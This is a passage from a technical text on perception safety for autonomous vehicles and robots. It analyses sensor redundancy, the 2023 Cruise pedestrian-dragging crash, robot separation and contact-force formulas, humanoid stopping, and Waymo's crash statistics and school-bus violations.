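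Engineers can look for common causes by collecting one channel's failures and checking how the other performed at those moments. To show that the lidar channel misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the dangers that the camera channel misses, they would need about 3,000 independent camera failures with no lidar miss in any of them. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of driving. They could use milder errors, which are much more common, but then they would have to argue that serious errors are no more correlated than mild ones.

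Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, show how easily a formula can hide the assumption. They rate each sensor's contribution to a capability between 0 and 1 and combine the ratings as

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

Two sensors rated 0.9 therefore score 0.99. The same formula gives the probability that at least one of several independent sensors works. Ferreira and Fallahi state that their score is not a probability and does not assume independence, and that engineers have to model common causes of failure separately. Anyone who copied the 0.99 into a safety case as a detection rate would be implying evidence that does not exist.

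### Different kinds of redundancy

Redundancy can mean duplicate sensors, different sensors, different algorithms or prediction over time. Each protects against different failures:

| Redundancy | Example | Helps with | Can still fail because of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sensors | Two identical front cameras | A broken camera | Glare, fog, or an error in the network they share |
| Different sensors | Camera and lidar | Darkness, or a shape that only one of them detects | Dense fog, or objects missing from both training sets |
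| Different algorithms | Two ways to find vehicles in camera images | An unfamiliar shape that defeats one method | Anything that spoils the images |
| Prediction over time | A tracker that expects a car to stay in view | Brief misses | An object that no sensor has ever detected |

Mobileye also uses different algorithms inside its camera channel. One recognises vehicles by their appearance in a single image, and another triangulates their position from several cameras. A lorry with an unusual shape might cause only the first to fail, because triangulation does not depend on recognising the lorry's appearance, but low sun could cause both to fail. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, are more sceptical about groups of learned models that combine their answers. Such groups often perform better than a single model, but there is no reason to suppose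 that their members fail independently.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) therefore adds a conventional, deterministic perception path behind several learned ones. This makes shared training errors less likely, but different methods disagree more often. *The Safety Shell* (2023) notes that many insignificant differences between perception systems can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle. Checking only whether the planned path is safe should cause fewer of these stops than comparing every object.

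The BMW Personal Pilot L3, a system that lets the driver hand over control in some conditions, works roughly this way. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), each sensor channel supplies its own safety constraint, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if its current state violates at least two of them. The framework still requires developers to build each channel to its original level of integrity, so redundancy does not justify less rigorous channels in that design.

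Two different sensors also provide redundancy only for what both can measure. Lidar can confirm that something is in the road, but it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. Suppose a car detects people with both camera and lidar but relies on the camera alone to tell a waiting child from a post. Multiplying the two sensors' failure rates may then give the rate at which the car misses the child, but not the rate at which it mistakes her for a post.

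### Predicting what the sensors should report

Jha and colleagues develop the idea of a single predictive model, which Bloomfield and Rushby also favour, and call it predictive processing. The sensor software compares each reading with the model's prediction and returns the difference, the prediction error. A small error leads to a small correction of the model, while a large one is a warning that a sensor is faulty, the model is wrong, or something unexpected has happened on the road.

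Jha and colleagues compare the method to a Kalman filter, a standard way to combine predictions with noisy measurements. Suppose the model predicts that the car ahead is 40 metres away, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and a radar with a standard deviation of 1 metre measures 38 metres. The filter gives the difference a weight of 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²) = 0.2 and moves the estimate to 39.6 metres. The expected spread of the difference is about 1.1 metres, so a difference of 2 metres is not unusual. If the radar measured 20 metres, the difference would be 18 times the expected spread, and the software would have to find the cause.

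Predictive processing applies the same idea to labels. The model can consider several labels for an object and favour the one with the smallest prediction error. Bicycles usually travel with the traffic and pedestrians often cross it, so the two labels lead to different predicted positions. In Tempe, Herzberg moved about 1.7 metres to the right each second, while the software's prediction for a bicycle kept her in her lane. If the lidar's position error was about 0.2 metres, the prediction would have been wrong by more than eight times that amount after one second, enough for the software to reject that path.

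A second, slower layer uses general knowledge to deal with surprises. If the camera detects a bicycle on a motorway where it had identified a van, this layer can infer that the bicycle is painted on the van. It can also add a possible vehicle behind a lorry that blocks the view, so that the planner allows for one before any sensor detects it.

The method can fail when the sensor that disagrees with the model is the correct one. Jha and colleagues suggest that if only one sensor or one type of sensor disagrees, the car can ignore it for a while and rely on the others. But radar may be the first to detect a stopped lorry that the cameras cannot distinguish from the sky. A safe design would slow the car while it checked the disagreement, even though this would sometimes slow the car needlessly.

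Errors that persist from the start produce no surprise, as with the white lorries in Bloomfield and Rushby's example. Jha and colleagues propose to find such errors during development with a few million miles of simulated driving, including rain and fog. Testing for rare failures would take far more miles, but a system that is blind to, say, all red cars fails often. The simulation can reveal the error only if it includes the kind of object that the system cannot detect.

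Predictive processing may also weaken the independence that Mobileye relies on. If the camera and lidar software both use predictions from one model, an error in that model can cause errors in both. Using a separate model for each channel would avoid this, but each model would have less information for correcting its errors. Jha and colleagues present a concept, without mathematics or a case study, so they do not show how large either effect would be.

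### Driving with cameras alone

Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* contrasts Tesla's reliance on cameras with the cameras, radar and lidar of Mobileye's planned robotaxis. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that people drive by sight on roads built for human eyes, and that cameras are cheap enough to put on every car. He also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which to rely on when they disagree.

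Mobileye accepts part of this case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose cameras as the main sensor because they are cheap, have high resolution and can show lane markings and traffic lights. They say cameras have two main weaknesses, estimating distance and coping with low sun or bad weather, and they use radar and lidar to compensate. Carmakers disagreed about this early on. The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) reported that Jon Lauckner, then General Motors' technology chief, considered lidar critical, largely because it measures in three dimensions.

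The argument about disagreement holds for some software but not for sensors in general. An additional sensor cannot reduce the information available, so the best possible program with lidar is at least as good as the best without it. A badly designed program can still perform worse with lidar than without it. Jha and colleagues note that Uber's tracker prioritized one sensor system and then another, which contributed to the changing labels in Tempe. But if engineers remove the second sensor, the car loses a warning that the first may be wrong.

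Weather is the strongest practical objection to relying on cameras alone. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's supervised driving software after four crashes in reduced visibility, such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Extra cameras facing the same way would have the same difficulty. The safety case for a camera-only car therefore needs reliable evidence that the car detects when it cannot see far enough and slows down in time.

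Without a second kind of sensor, a developer has little basis for multiplying failure rates and has to demonstrate the overall failure rate directly. A very large fleet makes this more feasible. A million cars with the same software version, each driving for one hour a day, would drive 30 million hours in a month, which is enough to show a rate below one failure per 10 million hours if no failures occur. If human drivers were supervising, the developer would also have to establish what the car would have done each time a driver took over.

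## When stopping is not a safe default: the 2023 Cruise crash and working robots

Some machines have no safe default like the emergency stop in the earlier examples. They must choose between several ways of stopping, and the wrong choice can injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it.

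Cruise (2024) released two investigations of the crash in one document. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data, although Cruise redacted parts of that analysis. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both investigations and drew safety lessons that neither set out to provide.

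### Before the impact

At 9:29 pm the Cruise car, with nobody inside, pulled away from a green light alongside a Nissan in the lane to its left. A woman had started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. During the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph because its prediction model forecast that she would be out of the way in time. Oncoming traffic then made her stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan's driver hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, then fled.

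Cruise's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it used those paths only to check whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. It could not predict that the Nissan might knock the woman into the car's lane.

She landed in the lane 6.55 metres ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped in time only if it had sent a braking command the moment she landed. The car sent one about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Few systems could have done much better from there. With the half-second reaction time and 7 m/s² braking used earlier, a car would still have hit her at about 13 mph. Slowing down while she was on the crosswalk would have given the car more room. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*,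 points out that California's traffic code requires drivers to do so.

The software last labelled the pedestrian correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. It braked because it had detected "occupied space" ahead, which it treated by default as a possible pedestrian. This part of the design worked as a class-agnostic guard should, but too late to prevent the collision.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or moved it out of traffic. It based the choice on the kind of object involved, the side of the car that had been hit, and the estimated severity. Here, it chose to pull over:

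| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits her, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her and the anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds puts the car into a fault state |
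| 8.8 | The car stops for good, with its left rear wheel on her legs |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph.

The software worked out which side of the car had been hit from the positions of tracked objects just before the impact. At such close range, the lidars that supplied those positions could detect only one of the pedestrian's legs, which was raised and bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. Its rules required an emergency stop after a frontal impact of this kind, but an "outermost lane stop" after a side impact.

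A second error then set the car moving. It was already in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for that kind of stop, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane. The software therefore rejected the position and searched for another. If either the impact location or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The object label had no effect on this choice. Cruise's rules treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a pedestrian, so Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification as a contributing factor. In Tempe the label determined the predicted path, but here the car needed the woman's position. A safety case for Cruise's fallback would have needed evidence that the car could locate a person it had just hit, so close that its own body blocked the lidar. Tests of a pedestrian detector at 50 metres don't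 provide that evidence. Cruise's mileage provided very little either, because this was the fleet's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles and it had hardly ever had to make this choice.

The car had other evidence that someone was underneath. The left side camera captured her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them, and Koopman infers that its training data had not included such images. The car had also bumped over something, and an object it had tracked as a pedestrian for more than half a minute had disappeared a few feet away. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

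A check on the wheels, which Cruise had included to detect malfunctions, finally stopped the car. It detected that one wheel was turning out of step with the others but did not identify the cause. Without that check, the car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet.

### Waiting before moving

If a person is trapped under the car, staying still is the only safe choice of the two. If nobody is there, staying still blocks a lane, which is usually tolerable for a short time on a city street. By the intersection rule from the taxiing example, a car that cannot rule out a trapped person should therefore stay still.

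San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work. Koopman suggests that these complaints may have led Cruise to make its cars pull over, but the published investigation gives no reason beyond reaching a "minimal risk condition". This industry term means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the minimum. Pulling over is also sometimes necessary for safety, because on a motorway, a car that stays in its lane after a minor side impact may be hit from behind at high speed.

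Koopman proposes that the car wait for remote staff before moving. Cruise's assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One operator later described seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. On a street with a 25 mph limit, waiting ten seconds would have had little downside and would have let a person assess what the software had misjudged.

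Waiting makes the safety case depend on the remote connection and the staff instead, and either can fail. Cruise first rated this crash's severity as "minor", based on a description from the assistance centre. The rule would therefore have to keep the car still if the connection failed or the operator could not tell where the pedestrian was. It would also need an exception for fast roads, which the car would have to recognise reliably. That is probably easier than detecting a person underneath the car, since the car can rely mostly on the map and the speed limit.

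### The recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its automated driving systems. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), places the defect in the subsystem that detects collisions and selects the response. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying the subsystem could make the car try to pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision" response. Cruise sent an over-the-air update to its supervised test cars and said it would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Cruise Llc*.

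The recall addressed what the car does after a collision, but not its acceleration towards a pedestrian on a crosswalk or its failure to anticipate that the Nissan would hit her. Koopman regards both as safety problems in their own right, since other road users will go on causing crashes near driverless cars. It is fairly easy to foresee that a person could be thrown from one lane into the next, though some Cruise staff had called the scenario an "insane hypothetical".

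More than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October, but Cruise did not point it out in its first meetings with regulators and left it out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. An assessor who relies on a developer's incident reports has to consider how the developer decides what to include.

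### Keeping people away from a moving arm

An industrial robot arm fixed to the floor has a much simpler fallback, because it can usually stop and stay stopped without harming anyone. The main international safety standard for such robots is ISO 10218. Its current edition, from 2025, includes requirements for robots that share a workspace with people, which ISO had published separately in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066.

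One of the permitted methods is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops early enough that the person cannot reach it while it is still moving dangerously. The minimum distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + d_s + C + Z.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and d_s is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for any part of the body that gets past the sensor before the sensor responds, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

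Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the usual design value, while the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the robot 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it starts to brake and, if it slows evenly, another 0.15 metres while braking. The total is 0.89 metres before allowances.

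The allowances can be as large as the rest of the distance. If a person's hand can be 0.85 metres ahead of the point where the sensor first detects them, and position errors add 0.1 metres, the distance rises to 1.84 metres. Slowing the robot to 0.25 metres a second, with the same braking strength, cuts the distance before allowances to about 0.3 metres, mostly because the robot stops sooner and the person has less time to approach.

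Like the lidar guard for cars, this method needs only an object's presence and distance, not its label. The robot can treat a trolley as a person walking at 1.6 metres a second. Lamp posts and children at the kerb made this difficult on the road, but a factory has fewer such problems. Its layout is known, engineers can map fixed objects in advance, and a needless stop loses production time but doesn't endanger traffic behind. The safety case still has to show that the sensor detects people throughout the area, including someone crouching or partly behind a machine, and that nobody is likely to run.

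### The death in Goseong

On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, grabbed a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check this one. News reports around the world said that the robot had mistaken him for a box of vegetables.

The police gave the Associated Press a different account. The head of investigations at the local station described the robot as a simple machine that picks up boxes and puts them on pallets, without advanced artificial intelligence. Another officer said that its sensors were designed to identify boxes, and that security footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which might have triggered the robot. He rejected the idea that the robot had mistaken a person for a box. The police thought human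 error was a more likely cause than a machine fault, but were still examining both.

These statements came from the first days of an investigation, so they do not establish why the robot could still move with someone in reach. Even so, they make it misleading to say that the robot mistook a man for a box. To make that mistake as a classifier does, the robot would have needed a category for people. If its sensor registered only whether a box was in position, it had no way to represent that a person was there too.

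A better classifier would have been an odd remedy, because the man could have been protected without one. A separate sensor that stopped the arm whenever anyone came within reach would have worked whether or not he was holding a box. Cutting and locking off the power before the inspection would have protected him without any sensor. But some checks require a robot to move, and during those it should move slowly and under the technician's direct control.

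Boxes enter the robot's workspace all day, and a presence sensor that reacted to everything would stop the robot for each one. Engineers usually solve this by making the opening too small for a person, or by letting the sensor ignore an object only if it arrives on the conveyor with the expected size and at the expected moment. Either approach is easier to analyse than a network that distinguishes people from boxes by appearance. A technician who steps inside the fence has bypassed both, so maintenance procedures matter as much as the sensors.

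### A camera-based safety system for robot arms

Conventional safety sensors cannot tell an authorised operator from an intruder, or ordinary work from a dangerous action. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this causes needless stops and hidden risks. They built a camera-based system that runs on two inexpensive computers beside the robot.

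Each computer runs a neural network that detects people in the camera images, converts their positions into distances from the robot, and issues its own control signal. The robot stops if anyone is closer than a set distance, slows down if someone is a little further away, and otherwise runs at full speed. The computers also check each other by exchanging regular "heartbeat" messages and measuring each other's supply voltage. If a processing cycle takes too long, the computer triggers an emergency stop.

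The "LLM" in the title is a large language model, which the team used only during design. It helped turn the text of ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, into a formula that engineers could check. The running system uses only the fixed formula. The team aimed for the standard's Category 3 rating, which means no single fault may disable the safety function, and Performance Level d, which means dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours.

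In tests over 10,000 processing cycles, the system took an average of 35 to 40 milliseconds from image to safety signal, depending on the scene, and never more than 57.66 milliseconds. That is well within the 100 milliseconds assumed in the example above. The tests don't prove that a cycle can't take longer, but if one exceeds the time limit, the system should stop the robot instead of letting it act on old information.

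The team also introduced four faults and measured how quickly the system responded:

| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat lost | 0.05 s | 40 s |
| Neural processor stuck | 0.002 s | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage too low | 0.04 s | 40 s |
| Sensor fault | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

The sensor-fault threshold is deliberately set at two seconds, because passing noise would trigger a shorter one. A person can walk 3.2 metres in that time. The other computer is supposed to keep protecting them, but it can do so only if the fault has not affected its images too. The robot also depends on a single computer during a 40-second restart.

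The formula itself looks too lenient. It requires the distance to be at least

v_max × T + 1.5 × d_brake,

where v_max is the greatest speed at which the person and the robot approach each other, T is the time from image to safety signal, and d_brake is the robot's braking distance. With the speeds from the earlier example and T = 0.058 seconds, the result is 2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.15, or about 0.38 metres. The separation formula gives 0.78 metres for the same reaction time. The person keeps walking for the 0.3 seconds in which the robot brakes and covers 0.48 metres, but the extra half of the braking distance allows for only 0.075. Huang and colleagues say that engineers must verify what the language model extracts from a standard, and this is the kind of error they would have to look for.

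A larger gap in the evidence is how often the network misses people. Huang and colleagues measured how fast the system responds because they argue that its safety depends mainly on response time once the braking distance is fixed. That is true only when the network detects the person. They tested a scene with a partly hidden worker but reported only timings for it. Like a duplicate camera, the second computer adds little protection against missed people if it runs the same network on similar images. The team presents the system as a practical route towards certification and does not claim that it is certified.

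The functions that depend on recognising what an object is or what a person is doing performed much worse. The team scored them by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen abnormal example as more suspicious than a normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. For unusual objects, the system averaged 0.68 over three datasets and scored only 0.45 on one of them. For unusual behaviour, it averaged 0.75. These tests ran on a separate workstation rather than on the computers beside the robot. Functions that score this low might support an extra warning, but the decision to stop should not depend on them.

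### Robots that fall or drop things

Machinery standards distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop, which Huang and colleagues use, brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on. A floor-mounted arm with working brakes normally comes to rest after any of them.

A two-legged humanoid robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power can make it fall. If a robot 1.6 metres tall topples like a rigid pole of even weight, its top hits the floor at √(3gh), or nearly 7 metres a second, and anyone within about 1.6 metres could be in the way. A real robot would fold at the joints, which would change these figures, but it would still be a heavy machine falling in an unpredictable direction. A robot that freezes every joint in mid-stride can also fall, even with the power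 on.

A humanoid can stop more safely by taking a last step and kneeling or sitting down. If kneeling takes two seconds and the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the separation formula implies that an approaching person covers 3.4 metres before the robot is down. In a crowded workplace, few people would be that far away. The manoeuvre also depends on perception, as Cruise's pull-over did, because the robot has to detect that the floor beside it is clear and that nobody is where it will kneel.

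The rules for industrial robots were developed for machines that stay upright without power. In 2025 ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, on legs or wheels. That year a study group at the engineering association IEEE also named stability as a priority for humanoid standards. Until such standards are complete, a developer cannot simply cite an existing emergency-stop requirement as evidence that the robot is safe after stopping. The safety case has to describe how the robot comes to rest from each posture and show that people stay clear while it does. Some developers may find it easier to keep people out of the area altogether, but doing so removes much of the reason for building a humanoid.

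Robots that hold something have a related problem. A vacuum gripper that loses power may drop its load on someone's feet. A gripper that locks shut when the power fails avoids this, but if it is holding a person's hand, it keeps squeezing. An arm that has pinned someone against a conveyor can keep pressing after its brakes engage. ISO 10218 therefore requires a way to move the arm without drive power, so that rescuers can free a trapped person. Whether the robot should hold on or let go depends on what it is holding, which a sensor that registers only presence and distance cannot identify.

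### Robots that touch people

Separation monitoring also cannot protect a person the robot is supposed to touch. ISO/TS 15066 introduced limits on the force and pressure of contact between robots and different parts of the human body. On the chest, for instance, it allows 140 newtons of sustained force and twice that in a brief impact.

The link between speed and force follows from a simple model in which the body behaves like a spring of stiffness k. At the moment of deepest contact, the spring has absorbed the energy of the collision:

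½μv² = F²/2k, which gives F = v√(μk).

Here v is the impact speed, F the greatest force, and μ the effective mass, which combines the moving masses of the robot and the person. The specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. With an effective mass of 11 kilograms, an impact at 0.5 metres a second produces about 260 newtons, just within the limit for a brief impact. At 1 metre a second the force doubles to about 520 newtons, well above the limit. At a given speed, the force doesn't depend on whether the robot classified the person correctly, so a speed limit reduces the harm from a wrong label without making wrong labels rarer.

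The calculation assumes a blunt, padded surface. A robot that holds a kitchen knife can injure someone with a few newtons, since the force acts on a very small area. The robot's own hand may be certified for contact, but the safety of the whole depends on what it has picked up. How much low speed and force help therefore varies between tasks:

| Task | Possible error | Effect of low speed and force |
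|---|---|---|
| Lifting a box beside someone | The robot grips an arm instead | Large, if the grip is limited too |
| Handing over scissors | It offers the blades | Moderate, because the person has time to react but can still be cut |
| Moving a patient's leg under a blanket | It misjudges where the knee is | Moderate, because a gentle pull can still injure a weak joint |
| Fetching medicine | It brings the wrong bottle | None |

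Some tasks also need more force than the limits would allow in a collision. Lifting a person of 70 kilograms takes about 690 newtons. A care robot can spread that force over a large area, but it has to place its arms under the back and thighs, not the neck, so its perception system has to identify parts of the body and locate them accurately, often through bedclothes. Stopping halfway leaves the patient in the air, which is tolerable for a minute if the arms hold but dangerous if they give way. The developer can reduce the risk by having the robot move slowly, measure the load on each arm and lift a few centimetres first to check that the weight is where it should be. These measurements can reveal some, but not all, badly placed arms without a classifier.

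When the robot delivers medicine, moving gently does not prevent the patient from taking the wrong drug. The safety case has to rely on identifying the bottle, but not necessarily with a network that recognises bottles by appearance. A barcode on the label includes a check digit that catches most reading errors, and the robot can withhold any bottle whose code does not match the prescription. A nurse or the patient can then read the name as a second check. Without the barcode, the developer would need 30,000 independent, error-free deliveries to show, by the 3/n rule, that the network brings the wrong bottle less than once in 10,000 deliveries.

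## Waymo and stopped school buses: what a fleet's record says about its perception

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's crash comparisons, they injure far fewer people than human drivers do in the same places. In the autumn of 2025, some of these robotaxis stopped for school buses and then drove past them, sometimes while children were getting on or off. The cars hit nobody, so these events do not appear in the crash record.

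### The crash record

Waymo counts a crash whoever was at fault. It then estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
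| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% fewer |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates with the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count of independent events varies by chance. For three serious crashes, this method gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%, if the human rate is exact. The range is 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and 84% to 97% for pedestrian injuries.

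Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so others can repeat it. Academic reviewers have checked the method. The latest peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo has since applied the same method to nearly five times the distance, with similar results.

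The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, independently compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, as Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reported. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers'. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they include later driving and leave out crashes without injuries, so both results may be correct.

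### Objections to the human benchmark

The human crash figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Comparing Waymo's cars with these figures shows what would happen if the cars replaced average local driving. Waymo acknowledges that it does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive person. Nobody can calculate a crash rate per mile for sober, attentive people because the number of miles they drive is unknown.

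People also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. That figure is a national estimate, and the true share may vary between cities. The correction accounts for less than half of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%.

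Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its cities have little snow, and the benchmark excludes freeways. Quartz (2026) reports a related objection from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo car stopped abruptly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the crash would not count. Waymo excludes these crashes because police data on human drivers also exclude them. These objections make the exact size of the reduction uncertain, but the benchmark for injury crashes would have to be more than five times too high for there to be no reduction.

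### Why the cars drove past school buses

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on a hinged arm while children get on or off. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and remain stopped. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo's behaviour around school buses in response to media reports, according to the document that opened the investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

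The Austin school district films passing cars with cameras on its buses. By late November it had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), a car drove past while a student "was still in the road". The district had also asked Waymo not to operate when children were travelling to and from school. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply.

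Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

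On this account, the cars had recognised the buses. Two rules applied to anything labelled "school bus", one to wait and one to keep out of the way, and a wrong prediction led the software to follow the second. Better recognition of school buses would not have corrected that error.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing an increase in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, they updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritise waiting for the lights and stop arm. Waymo filed the recall in December. It linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

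### Violations after the update

By January 2026, Waymo had committed at least four more violations in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) put the total at 23 in Austin, plus nine in Atlanta since May 2025.

The NTSB opened its own inquiry on 23 January and published a preliminary account of one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on the other side of an undivided road. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car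 then drove past. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

The known causes therefore differ:

| Event | What the car recognised | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered by the recall | A school bus, by Waymo's account | Prediction and planning |
| 12 January 2026 | A possible school bus, but it asked whether the signals were active | A wrong answer from remote assistance. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause |
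| Other violations after the update | Not public | Unknown |

None of this evidence establishes that a classifier error caused a violation. Perception may have contributed on 12 January, since the car sent a query about signals that were plainly active. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that Waymo was working on recognising the lights, but it does not show that the cars had misread them.

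On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it was considering had occurred after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA intends to find out whether the later violations had a different cause from the one Waymo fixed.

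The January case also shows a weakness in how the car used remote assistance. Waiting was acceptable whether or not the bus's signals were active, so under the intersection rule the car should have stayed where it was. Instead, the agent wrongly said the signals were inactive, and the car drove past a loading bus. The opposite error would only have caused a short delay. Waymo could require stronger evidence before the car proceeds, for example by keeping it still until its own sensors also detect that the arms have retracted.

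Waymo maintains that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who once committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That may be true, but a comparison needs the number of buses each group encountered. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the United States. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent stops without a violation would show a rate below 1 in 1,000, so the company could test a remedy fairly quickly. It would need an independent count of violations, such as from the buses' cameras, because a car that failed to recognise a stop arm would not record passing one.

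### A clear lane that the car must not use

The lane beside a stopped school bus may be empty, so the class-agnostic guards described earlier would not stop the car. Only the bus, its lights and its stop arm indicate that a child may soon cross, perhaps from behind the bus, where no sensor can detect them.

The absence of collisions provides little reassurance. If the 23 violations in Austin were independent, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 12% of such passes end in a collision. That limit is far above any acceptable risk to children getting off a bus.

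A guard could reduce the harm by making the car crawl past every large stationary vehicle. At 5 mph, with the half-second reaction time and 7 m/s² braking used earlier, the car would stop in about 1.5 metres. But it would also crawl past every parked lorry, and passing a stopped school bus slowly is still illegal. The Austin district asked Waymo to suspend the service for part of each school day, which would have changed the operational design domain so that the cars didn't need to recognise the district's buses. Waymo refused, according to CBS News.

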